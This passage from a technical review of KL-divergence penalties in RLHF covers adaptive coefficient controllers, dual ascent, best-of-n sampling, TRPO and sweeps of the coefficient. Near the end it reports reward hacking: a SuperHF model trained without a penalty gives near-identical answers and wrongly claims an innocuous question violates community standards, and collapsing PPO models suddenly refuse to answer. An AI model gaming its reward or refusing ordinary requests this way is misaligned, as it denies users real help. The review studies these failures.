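where I is the running sum of errors and Δe is the change in the error since the last step. The target is 0.15 nats per token, and the aim is to stay in a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20. For comparison, 6 nats over the 24 tokens of Ziegler's continuations is 0.25 nats per token. Zhou smooths the measured KL with a moving average that has a decay of 0.9, keeps I between −5 and 5 and β between 0.001 and 100, and switches the Δe term off for the first 100 steps.

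Because β accumulates every factor, the proportional term, in e, acts as integral control of ln β. The integral term, in I, integrates the error twice, which tends to increase overshoot, and the derivative term, in Δe, acts as proportional control. Stooke and colleagues get damping from a proportional term, so the equivalent in Zhou's formula is the derivative gain, which is zero during the opening steps, when the KL has furthest to rise.

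These gains also change β quickly. If the error is divided by the target, as Zhou recommends, a KL of zero lowers β by 35 percent at the first step and by 55 percent at the fifth, when I reaches its limit. Ten steps at zero would shrink β about a thousandfold, so the lower bound may matter more than the gains early in a run.

Zhou states that PID settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional update, and sets design goals of a rise time under 200 steps and an overshoot below 10 percent. During adaptation at test time, where the loss penalizes divergence from a slowly moving average of the policy, the median KL was 0.16 and the 95th percentile 0.19, inside the corridor. Without the safety controls, the KL rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This is decent evidence that the system needed some control of the KL, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the PID terms, and a simpler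 rule might have worked as well.

A simpler rule from the same year appears in Gao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *PowerGenie*, where PPO serves as a baseline for generating electronic circuits with a 10-million-parameter model:

new β = β · exp( 0.1 · (KL − 0.1) )

β starts at 0.01 and stays between 0.0001 and 10, and training lasts 500 steps. The important difference from Ziegler's rule is that the error is in nats and isn't clipped. The table compares how much β changes in one update under three rules, each with its own KL measure and target.

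| Measured KL | Schulman and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −50% | −2% | −1% |
| Half the target | −50% | −2% | −0.5% |
| 10 percent above the target | no change | +1% | +0.1% |
| Twice the target | +100% | +2% | +1% |
| Ten times the target | +100% | +2% | +9% |

The exponential rule lowers β slowly, because the KL cannot be more than 0.1 below its target, but it can raise β quickly when the KL rises far above the target. This seems sensible, since a KL that is too high for a while usually does more harm than one that is too low. However, the constant 0.1 doesn't transfer to other targets. With a target of 6 nats, it would cut β by 45 percent at every update while the KL was near zero.

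A dead band stops β from reacting to small measurement errors, but the controller doesn't correct the KL within the band. Smoothing reduces noise but delays the response, by roughly ten steps with Zhou's setting, and the delay encourages oscillation. Bounds limit how far β can drift while the controller is getting no useful response. A controller can have a target range without having a dead band. Zhou's formula, for example, responds to any deviation from 0.15, even inside its target range.

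### How controllers fail

The most basic failure occurs when the policy cannot reach the target by increasing its reward, as with the target of 3 nats in the earlier example with a right-or-wrong reward. Ziegler's controller then lowers β by 2 percent per update indefinitely. After 500 updates, β has fallen from 0.15 to 0.000006, effectively removing the penalty. If the policy then drifts past 3 nats for reasons unrelated to reward, β needs about 500 updates to return to 0.15. Engineers call this problem windup. A lower bound of 0.001 on β would halve the recovery time to about 250 updates.

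A target that is too low can cause windup in the other direction. According to Hugging Face, the original code rescales the rewards in each minibatch, including the KL penalty, to unit variance. Once the penalty makes up nearly all of the reward, a larger β barely changes the rescaled values. If the KL stays above the target, β rises by 2 percent per update with almost no effect, and later it has to come all the way back down.

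A poor initial β matters much more here than under the 2017 rule. If it starts ten times too high, correcting it takes about 115 updates at a gain of 0.1 and about 1,800 at a gain of 0.0064, and the policy hardly moves for most of that time. Starting too low is worse, because the policy can exploit the reward model before β rises enough to prevent it. The controller will eventually bring the KL back to 6 nats, but a policy that has reached 15 nats and returned may not resemble one that never drifted that far.

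Ordinary sampling noise is a lesser danger. With the noise in the earlier 8-nat example, a batch of 1,024 responses gives a standard error of 1.6 percent of the target, which moves β by about 0.16 percent. Smaller batches give noisier estimates, but the library form reduces the gain in proportion to batch size. As long as the errors stay within the clipping range, the random movement of β over a given number of responses is therefore the same at any batch size. With a fixed gain, smaller batches would increase this movement.

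Systematic errors in the KL estimate are more serious. The average log-ratio is an unbiased estimate of the KL only if the code computes log-probabilities under the same distribution from which the responses were sampled. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so the code has to apply the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities. When Hugging Face left out that step in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

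A mismatch can even make the average log-ratio negative, which is impossible for a true KL. The controller treats a negative value like any other value far below the target and lowers β by 2 percent, even though the real divergence may be growing. Hugging Face suggests that the optimizer problem can also make the measured KL negative. In their account, large early updates make the penalty too large, and training then concentrates on reducing it until the measured KL falls below zero. Gao and colleagues define the KL at each position as a sum over every possible next token, which can never be negative. Their vocabulary has 1,029 tokens, compared with 50,257 for GPT-2, so the full sum takes much less computation.

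Response length is a further complication. Ziegler's style tasks avoided it because the code always generated 24 tokens, even if it sampled an end-of-text token earlier. In most later training, the policy's output determines when a response ends. If the average response grows from 200 to 800 tokens during a run, a controller with a target for the whole response will raise β until the total comes back down, either because the divergence per token has fallen to a quarter of its former value or because responses have become shorter. A per-token target instead allows the total divergence to grow with length. With Zhou's target of 0.15 nats per token, a 200-token response can diverge by 30 nats and an 800-token response by 120 without the controller changing β.

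## How can the divergence be limited instead of penalized?

A developer who trusts the reward model within about 8 nats of the reference policy may want to enforce that limit directly. The usual ways are to adjust β to keep the KL within the limit, to stop training when the KL reaches it, or to choose among samples from the reference policy. Many algorithms also restrict the size of each update, but that does not limit the divergence from the reference.

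### Letting the limit set β

With a limit of ε nats, the reward and the constraint combine into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = E[r] − β · (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ε)

Training alternates between two kinds of update. Policy updates raise L, and updates to β lower it. The derivative of L with respect to β is ε − KL, so a small step downhill gives

new β = max(0, β + η · (KL − ε))

where η is a step size. This method is usually called dual ascent. The maximum with zero is there because a negative β would pay the policy to diverge.

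If the policy reached its optimum for every β, the Lagrangian L would equal β ln Z + βε. This function is convex in β, and its slope is zero exactly where the KL divergence equals the limit ε. With a small enough step size η, β would therefore converge to the limit's Lagrange multiplier. In practice, each policy update moves only part of the way to the optimum, which weakens this guarantee.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, observe that the coefficient β in Ziegler's controller changes like a Lagrange multiplier, because KL minus target is the gradient for that multiplier. Ziegler's rule and dual ascent always move β in the same direction, but by different amounts. Within its clipping range, Ziegler's rule equals dual ascent with step size η = 0.1 · β / target, which is 0.0025 when β = 0.15 and the target is 6 nats.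 The table compares single updates under the two rules with η fixed at this value.

| β before | Measured KL | New β, Ziegler's rule | New β, dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 nats | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| 0.15 | 6.6 nats | 0.1515 | 0.1515 |
| 0.15 | 60 nats | 0.153 | 0.285 |
| 0.01 | 3 nats | 0.0098 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0 nats | 0.0098 | 0 |

Dual ascent has no clipping, so a measured KL of 60 nats changes β a lot, even if the measurement is a fluke. It also changes β by an amount rather than a percentage, so if all rewards grow tenfold, η must too, whereas Ziegler's gain can stay the same. Dual ascent can reduce β to exactly zero, which is impossible for a rule that multiplies β by a positive factor.

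Letting β reach zero matters when the limit is slack, as with the earlier limit of 3 nats on a right-or-wrong reward, where the optimum never exceeds 1.61 nats. Starting from β = 0.15 with η = 0.0025 and the KL at 1.61 nats, dual ascent removes the penalty after about 43 updates and correctly leaves it off. If 3 nats were a target instead, holding the KL there would require a negative β. Ziegler's rule never produces a negative β, so its target acts as an upper limit in this case, which is how Moskovitz and colleagues describe it. When more divergence earns more reward, a limit and a target give the same result.

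The floor at zero also prevents most of the windup that affects Ziegler's controller. If the policy's divergence later rises to 4 nats, dual ascent raises β by 0.0025 per update, so β climbs from zero back to 0.15 in 60 updates. Ziegler's controller took about 500 in the earlier example.

Recent language-model work applies this update mostly to quantities other than KL. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each spending budget. A multiplier rises when the agent overspends more often than an allowed rate and falls when it overspends less often, but never drops below zero. Once training settles, the agent overspends at exactly the allowed rate on any budget whose multiplier is positive and not held down by a cap.

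*ARES* (2025) comes closer to a KL budget. It trains vision-language models to reason at length only on hard problems, and describes the KL loss as a "thinking budget". Each token's KL coefficient starts from a baseline that depends on the problem's difficulty, and is multiplied by a factor below 1 in stretches where the model is uncertain about what to write next. Adding this scheme to GRPO raised average accuracy on four visual-mathematics benchmarks from 53.4 to 54.7 percent. This is modest evidence for allowing more divergence where it is useful, but the comparison didn't test a cap on total divergence.

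### A fixed price above the limit

A limit doesn't always need a learned multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from Safe RLHF, a 2024 method that learns a multiplier for a limit on harmful output, and replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess. The ordinary KL penalty stays in place. The same device would work for KL itself:

E[r] − λ · max(0, KL − ε)

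The penalty is zero until the KL divergence reaches ε, then grows by λ for each additional nat. If λ exceeds the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the optimal policy satisfies the limit exactly, and raising λ further does not change it. In the two-response example, a limit of 0.368 nats has a multiplier of 0.455, so any λ above 0.455 gives the 90 percent policy. With λ = 0.3, the KL rises to 0.54 nats.

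So λ only needs to be large enough, which is easier than finding the right β. The drawback is that the penalty changes abruptly at the limit. When a policy's divergence is near ε, sampling noise can result in no penalty in one batch and the full penalty in the next, and a very large λ makes those jumps very large.

### Stopping at a KL budget

The simplest method is to stop training when the KL divergence reaches a set limit, or to choose a saved checkpoint from that point afterwards. This works with any algorithm and any reward scale, and it bounds the divergence of the model the developer keeps. It does not guarantee that the model earns the highest reward possible at that divergence.

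In an idealized case, stopping training early gives the same policy as a KL penalty. Suppose training starts from the reference with no penalty, and each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(a · r), where r is the response's reward and a is a small positive constant, then renormalizes. After k updates, the policy is the reference times exp(k · a · r), renormalized. This is the tilted policy for β = 1/(k · a), which is optimal under a KL penalty with coefficient β, so choosing when to stop is equivalent to choosing β. A real network doesn't follow this path exactly, so experiments are needed to determine whether stopping early matches a penalty in true quality.

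A run that stops at the first batch with an estimated KL above budget will tend to stop early, because the estimates are noisy and one high value among hundreds is enough to end the run. A safer procedure is to save checkpoints, measure each one afterwards on a larger fixed set of prompts, and keep the last one under budget. The precision then depends on the spacing between checkpoints. In the idealized case with normally distributed rewards, KL grows with the square of the number of updates, so if the run reaches 10 nats at update 500, a checkpoint from update 450 is at 8.1 nats.

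Stopping a run early may also leave other parts of training unfinished, such as a planned decrease in the learning rate. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that when developers combine several reward models, each may become unreliable at a different point, so no single checkpoint is right for all of them.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling limits the divergence without any training, because the user simply receives the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy. The KL of this procedure from the reference is at most

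ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy can be derived by ranking all possible responses by reward. We define u as the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single response from the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · u^(n−1). The KL is the average of that density's logarithm, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, under the best-of-n distribution. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

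For n = 16 the bound is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, and for n = 64 it is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats. Ties in reward make the true KL smaller than the bound. With the right-or-wrong reward and a 20 percent success rate, best-of-16 is correct 97 percent of the time at a KL of 1.44 nats.

Best-of-n sampling sets the firmest of these limits. The limit holds for each prompt separately, needs no measurement, and doesn't depend on the scale of the reward or on how wrong the reward model is. Best-of-n is also efficient. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, close to the maximum of 1.92 for any policy with the same KL of 1.84 nats. For n = 64, the figures are 2.34 and 2.52. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise found that best-of-n stays close to the optimal curve.

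The computation required for best-of-n sampling grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Reaching 8 nats takes about 8,100 responses per prompt, and 10 nats about 60,000. The sampling must be repeated each time someone uses the model. A developer can avoid this by training a new model to imitate the selected responses, but the KL bound doesn't automatically apply to that model.

### Limits on each update

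*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known hard limit on KL in reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, usually called TRPO, limits the per-update KL, which is measured between the old policy and the new one. TRPO estimates the new policy's performance using data from the old policy, and this estimate is reliable only while the two behave alike. The paper proves that the new policy's true performance is at least this estimate minus a coefficient times the largest KL between the two policies in any situation. Maximizing this lower bound at every update therefore never makes the policy worse.

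The proof uses a penalty whose coefficient is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the new policy's largest absolute expected advantage over the old one, where γ is the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 19,800, and the resulting steps would be tiny. The researchers found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably, so they used a hard limit on the divergence instead. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues explain both this hard limit and their adaptive β by the difficulty of finding one value that works for every problem and every stage of training.

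The practical algorithm departs further from the proof by limiting the average KL rather than the largest, and by estimating both the objective and the KL from samples. For each update, it approximates the objective with a linear function and the KL with a quadratic one, solves this simpler problem to find a direction, and then searches along that direction for an acceptable step. Improvement is no longer strictly guaranteed, but the 2015 paper reports that performance still tended to improve steadily.

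The natural policy gradient, an older method, uses the same update direction as TRPO but fixes the multiplier. According to the TRPO paper, enforcing the limit at each update instead gave significantly better results on larger problems. This favors limits over fixed coefficients, but the evidence comes from simulated control tasks and concerns a different divergence from the one in RLHF. TRPO never became standard for language models. PPO's clipping serves a similar purpose with simpler code, and TRPO does not work with networks that use dropout or share parameters between the policy and the value function.

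A per-update limit controls how fast the policy drifts from the reference, but not how far. For small changes, KL behaves like the square of a distance, so k steps of δ nats in the same direction lead to k² · δ nats, not k · δ. This relation is exact for normally distributed rewards and the idealized updates described above. At 0.01 nats per update, the policy is 1 nat from the reference after 10 updates, 9 nats after 30 and 100 nats after 100. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, 100 of them would come to only about 1 nat. Training on a steady reward presumably falls in between.

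The per-update KL can look even smaller in training logs, because code usually averages it over tokens. For example, the 0.0004 nats per token that Hugging Face logged early in training is about 0.01 nats over a 24-token response. If 25 of the roughly 1,950 updates in a run were that size and moved the policy in the same direction, they would reach the full target of 6 nats.

This is why people often misread the setting called `target_kl` in PPO code. In many programs it is a threshold on the per-update KL. When the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the current batch, the program skips the remaining gradient steps on that batch. It doesn't change β, and the measurement starts again from zero with the next batch. A developer who sets it to 0.01 to keep the policy near the reference will slow the drift but not limit it. One who sets it to 6, following Ziegler's target, will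 probably never trigger it. Some papers use the name differently. Moskovitz and colleagues list a "target KL" of 0.5 among their settings, meaning divergence from the initial model.

### Limiting the reward and minimizing the divergence

The best methods from Moskovitz and colleagues minimize the KL while requiring each reward to reach a set level, rather than maximizing the reward within a KL limit. They call this level the proxy point, where raising the learned reward further begins to lower true quality. Their approach builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which likened KL to a resource that the policy uses up.

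With a single reward, minimizing KL at a required mean reward gives the same family of tilted policies as before, and the multiplier on the reward is 1/β. With several rewards, each has its own multiplier, and these multipliers replace the weights a developer would otherwise choose by hand.

The experiments used GPT-2 to write the next utterance in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures overlap with the real utterance in words and phrasing. The other used a classifier and was 1 if the response had the same intent as the real one, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise. In place of human judgment, the researchers averaged three other measures of overlap and three of diversity. They chose these measures so that overoptimization would occur, and they say the average is not a model of human preferences.

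Each proxy point was found by training policies on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty, and finding the reward value at which the evaluation score peaked before falling. Because the two rewards, METEOR and intent, are correlated, a surface was also fitted to the evaluation score as a function of both. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the two separate peaks and gave better results when used as thresholds.

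They compared several ways of using the thresholds:

- Ordinary PPO maximized a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with Ziegler's controller on the KL.
- μ-PPO minimized the KL while keeping each reward at or above its threshold.
- ξ-PPO minimized the KL while keeping each reward equal to its threshold. Its multipliers could be negative, so it could push a reward back down.
- All-PPO maximized the rewards while keeping each at or below its threshold, with a limit on the KL.

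Over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO the intent score kept rising past its threshold, which may explain why it finished behind. All-PPO did worse, which the researchers attribute to instability from trying to increase a reward and limit it at the same time. When they trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained its performance better than ordinary PPO, whose weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

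The comparison was fair in the number of tuning runs, since ordinary PPO received ten, as many as the search for proxy points. But the thresholds had to be accurate. Setting them 10 percent lower made early progress faster but the final score worse, and setting them 10 percent higher brought overoptimization back. The method therefore replaces the choice of β with a choice of reward levels, which also requires evidence from outside the objective. Another variant searched for the thresholds during a single run twice as long and performed well, but the researchers caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

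Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that KL penalties and reward limits can both restrict the policy where the reward model's scores are still reliable, because neither accounts for where the reward model has training data. When every token in the responses was plausible under the distribution of that data, the reward model agreed with a better model on 75.9 percent of comparisons. When some tokens were implausible, it agreed on 58.1 percent, not far above chance. Their method lowers the estimated value of implausible tokens and leaves the others alone. A KL limit can't make this distinction, because a nat of movement counts the same in any direction.

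A second constraint can partly control the direction in which the model diverges. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) keeps the usual KL penalty but also requires the mix of viewpoints in a model's answers to stay close to a distribution the developer specifies. The exact solution changes how often each viewpoint appears, but the distribution of responses within each viewpoint is the same as under the KL-penalized objective alone.

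### Oscillation and convergence

Primal-dual methods update a policy and its multipliers together. Like the KL controller, they tend to overshoot the solution and then oscillate around it.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with a simple two-player game. One player chooses x to raise the product x · y, while the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size α at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outward. At α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps.

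Standard theory for such methods applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas developers deploy the last one. Even the average can converge slowly. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a result in which the constraint violation shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. In their experiments, they kept the multipliers within fixed bounds and used little momentum, because momentum kept a multiplier high long after the policy had met its constraint.

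The x · y example is more prone to oscillation than RLHF, however, because it has no KL term. Subtracting (c/2) · x² from the product adds a restoring force like that of a KL penalty. The distance then shrinks in the long run if c is greater than α. Oscillation therefore depends on the step size relative to the strength of the regularization.

The same calculation gives a rule for choosing the step size η in dual ascent on β. In the toy model of the controller, where each update closes a small part of the gap to the optimal KL, oscillations near the limit die out only if η is below β³/σ². For a limit of 6 nats and σ = 1, that is about 0.024. If the limit allows β to be half as large, η must be eight times smaller. Ziegler's rule makes this adjustment automatically. With normally distributed rewards, the target equals σ²/(2β²), so the rule's effective step size of 0.1 · β / target is 0.2 ·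 β³/σ², always a fifth of the maximum. This is a good reason to prefer a percentage rule to plain dual ascent, at least where the reward is close to normal.

Li and colleagues instead change the algorithm. In their optimistic version, each round first predicts the next policy and multipliers, then updates both using gradients computed at the predicted point. Each update therefore accounts for how the other is likely to change, which damps the rotation. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can reach any distribution over responses, and to a neighborhood of the optimum if the policy is a network. The size of that neighborhood depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

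The proof assumes bounded rewards, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and at least one policy that satisfies every constraint by some margin. Its constraints are on rewards, such as a minimum safety score, and a separate KL penalty with a fixed β supplies the restoring force. With a KL limit, β is the multiplier, so the force weakens as β falls and vanishes at zero. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to that case.

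Other recent work removes part of the interaction. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a DPO-style loss for the policy step, which cuts the number of models to train from three to two. It also bounds the loss in reward and the constraint violation. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximizes one group's reward while guaranteeing another group a minimum. The best policy for any multiplier has the tilted form, so Latham and Moharrami substitute that formula and search over the multiplier alone, without updating a policy along the way. With a single constraint, this is a convex problem in one variable, and they can prove guarantees for the solution that account for learning rewards from limited data.

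Their guarantees cover averages over a known set of prompts, not individual responses. They also require exact calculations with the tilted policy, which Latham and Moharrami call a substantial assumption for unrestricted text. A KL limit would be even simpler to solve for, because the optimal KL falls steadily as β rises, so bisection would find the right β. But each trial value of β needs an estimate of the tilted policy's KL. Reweighting N samples from the reference can only estimate KL up to ln N nats, and each trial beyond that would take a training run.

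## How sensitive are results to the coefficient?

Researchers measure sensitivity to β by training the same model several times with different values of β and comparing the results. The clearest pattern in these sweeps with PPO is that training breaks down when β is below some threshold. That threshold varies a lot between projects, and the variation may depend more on batch size, learning rate and reward scale than on the penalty itself.

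### Where training breaks down

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used PPO to make OpenLLaMA-3B more helpful and less harmful. Between β = 0.3 and β = 0.05, smaller coefficients gave higher final rewards. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the highest possible reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This pattern held across more than 20 runs. Setting the coefficient slightly above 0.05 therefore lowers the reward somewhat, but setting it slightly below can make the model collapse.

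Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) ran a finer sweep in *SuperHF*, training a version of LLaMA-7B with PPO at ten values of β. They scored the responses with a second reward model. It was trained on different prompts from the reward model that PPO optimized, but the two usually gave similar scores.

| β | Average reward at the end of training | Shortfall from the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | 1.01 |
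| 0.01 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | −2.77 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | −1.85 | none |
| 0.25 | −2.07 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | −2.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | −2.13 | 0.28 |

The original LLaMA-7B scored −2.73 on held-out prompts without any fine-tuning, so the runs at 0.1 and below seem to have gained nothing.

The peak at 0.2 is less certain than the drop in scores at lower coefficients. Each average covers 400 responses. Scores for the project's RLHF model had a standard deviation of 1.76, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.09. The difference in average score between 0.1 and 0.2 is about seven times the standard error of a difference, but the difference between 0.2 and 0.25 is less than twice that error. The averages at the four coefficients from 0.25 to 0.4 are statistically indistinguishable. The table appears to contain only one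 run per coefficient, so differences between random seeds add uncertainty.

Mukobi and colleagues had also tuned the other settings for their best PPO run, which used β = 0.2, and then changed only β. This favors 0.2, because a run at 0.05, for example, might have done better with a lower learning rate.

*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2024) reports a similar failure with a different measure. GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. PPO won most often with β = 0.2 and produced gibberish at 0.01. The threshold could be anywhere between these values, which differ by a factor of 20. The paper calls 0.2 the "initial" coefficient, so it may have changed during training.

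Even with a coefficient of 0.2, PPO barely improved the models. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions, the PPO-trained Llama-2-7B won 58 comparisons against its starting model, lost 52 and tied 387. A coefficient can therefore look safest because the policy hardly changes.

Human ratings can also peak at a middle value. For GPT-3 models trained with PPO, ratings were best at coefficients around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Results across a range as wide as 0 to 2 give little evidence of how much precision matters near the best value.

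### Why a smaller coefficient can lower the reward

Lowering β always raises the training reward of the exact optimal policy, so the objective can't be the cause of a drop in that reward at small β. Lin et al. and Mukobi et al. both attribute the drop to unstable training, in which the policy breaks down before it gets near the optimum.

In the collapses that Lin and colleagues describe, the model suddenly refuses to answer or writes incomplete sentences, the average response gets shorter, and the reward drops. The error of PPO's value network, which predicts how well a response will score, rises sharply before the collapse or at the same time.

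A plausible explanation is that the value network's predictions, which PPO uses to judge each token, fall out of date. With a weak penalty, the policy changes quickly, and predictions learned from its earlier responses become less accurate. PPO then reinforces the wrong tokens, which makes the responses worse and the predictions even less accurate. A stronger penalty slows these changes and keeps the policy's responses closer to text the value network was trained on.

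Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the value network, but none helped significantly. They then restarted collapsed runs from three iterations before the failure, with a new value network that trained alone for one iteration. The runs still tended to collapse after another 10 to 20 iterations, but they reached much higher rewards. The value network's poor predictions probably contribute to the collapses, although the restart also gave the policy extra training, which may have raised rewards too.

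SuperHF, the method Mukobi and colleagues propose, has no value network. It samples 16 responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains on it as ordinary supervised data, with a KL penalty. In their comparison of two coefficients, SuperHF earned slightly more reward with no penalty than at 0.35, as theory predicts. Across their tuning experiments, losses exploded in 37 percent of the PPO runs, while SuperHF remained stable.

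This comparison suggests that the drop in reward at small β comes from how PPO optimizes. It doesn't isolate the effect of the value network, because SuperHF also differs from PPO in other ways, including the direction of the KL divergence.

However, a stable optimizer doesn't prevent reward hacking. Without a KL penalty, the SuperHF model gave nearly the same response to very different prompts. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the conversation violated community standards.

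### Run length and learning rate

Most runs end before the policy reaches the optimum for a small β. The idealized updates from the discussion of early stopping show how much this matters. After k of them without a penalty, the policy is the reference tilted by exp(t · r), with t = a · k, where a sets the size of each update. With a penalty, t grows more slowly:

t = (1 − exp(−a · β · k)) / β

As k increases, t approaches 1/β, which gives the optimal policy. If the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gain in average reward equals t and the KL equals t²/2. The table uses a = 0.01.

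| β | Gain after 500 updates | KL after 500 updates | Gain at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.59 | 3.4 nats | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 3.93 | 7.7 nats | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4.42 | 9.8 nats | 20 |
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 11.9 nats | 100 |
| 0 | 5 | 12.5 nats | no limit |

Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the gain by five at the optimum, but increases it by only about 10 percent after 500 updates. Small coefficients therefore look nearly equivalent in short runs, at least while training remains stable.

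Now suppose training collapses whenever the KL exceeds 10 nats. The runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0 collapse around update 450, which leaves 0.05 as the best value in the table. If training lasts 1,000 updates, the run at 0.05 collapses soon after update 500, and β must be at least about 0.19 to prevent a collapse. Keeping 500 updates but doubling a, which corresponds roughly to doubling the learning rate, has the same effect.

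Real collapses don't happen at one fixed KL value, and how fast the KL changes probably matters too. Still, the example shows why a coefficient that worked in a short test can fail in a longer run, and why a sweep that keeps the learning rate fixed can overstate how much β matters.

### Training without a penalty

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) found in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* that PPO worked without any KL penalty. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Only about 0.2 percent of LLaMA-7B's parameters changed during training.

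They ran each setup three times. A pool of language models compared the trained models' responses to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. After 100 training steps, the average win rates were as follows.

| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary KL estimate, β = 0.02 | 46.7% |
| KL estimate with negative values set to zero, β = 0.02 | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |

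The model scored 37 percent before PPO, so running PPO mattered much more than whether it included a penalty. The reported standard errors are at most 0.2 percentage points, but they appear to reflect only differences between runs. The choice of instructions adds a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points to a win rate measured on 805 instructions. Comparing models on the same instructions reduces that error, but a gap of 1.5 points or less is still weak evidence that removing the penalty helps.

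The policies differed more than their win rates. By step 180, the KL was about six times as large without a penalty as with the ordinary estimate. The model trained without a penalty also wrote longer responses, averaging 218 tokens when asked for short biographies, compared with 171 for the model with a KL penalty. Its factual precision was 38.4 percent, compared with 39.4 percent with the penalty. Win rates rose with response length during the first 100 steps, so longer responses might account for some of the advantage.

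Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself limits how far the policy can move, but they lacked the resources to test this directly by training the full model without a penalty. LoRA can't be the full explanation, because Mukobi and colleagues also used it and their PPO runs failed at coefficients from 0 to 0.1.

### Batch size, reward scale and seeds

One large difference between these projects is the number of responses in each batch.

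| Source | Models | Responses per batch | Results by coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chegini and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B | 8 | 0.2 worked, 0.01 failed |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 16 | 0.15 and above worked, 0.1 and below failed |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 256 | 0 and 0.02 both worked |
| Lin and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B | 512 | 0.05 and above worked, lower values failed |

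The two projects with very small batches got their best results with a coefficient of 0.2, while the two with larger batches could use much smaller coefficients. This makes sense if noisy updates cause collapses, since an average over 8 responses has eight times the standard error of an average over 512. But the four projects also differ in their data, reward models and learning rates, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Larger batches aren't always better, either, since Lin and colleagues found training unstable with batches of both 128 and 2,048.

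The coefficients in the table are also hard to compare because the reward scales differ, even though all four projects subtract the penalty from the reward in much the same way. Mukobi and colleagues got better results when they whitened the rewards, which means rescaling them to a standard spread. If the whitening applied only to the reward model's score and the original standard deviation was about 1.76, then β = 0.2 on the whitened scale equals about 0.35 on the original one. Lin and colleagues subtracted a constant from their rewards, which leaves the scale unchanged.

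Random seeds matter most near the threshold. Mukobi and colleagues tested their chosen PPO settings with 20 seeds and found that the improvement was reliable, but a coefficient near the threshold might not be. Lin and colleagues ran their final settings with three seeds and kept the best model, which is a reasonable way to get a good model but can hide instability. If half of all runs collapse at some coefficient, there is still a seven in eight chance that at least one of three seeds will succeed.

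### When a strong penalty shortens responses

A very large β normally keeps the policy close to the reference, but Chegini and colleagues found that their method, SALSA, failed differently when β was high, with response length tending toward zero. SALSA's reference is a model whose weights are the average of two fine-tuned models, and the policy starts as a copy of one of them.

They call this a "KL-Hack" and explain that an empty response has no KL. In ordinary PPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the initial KL is zero at any response length. In SALSA, the policy differs from the averaged model from the start, and every token can add to the penalty. For example, at a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 10 nats. At β = 0.2, the penalty is 2 units of reward, and halving the response would reduce it by 1. At β = 0.01, halving the response would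 reduce the penalty by only 0.05.

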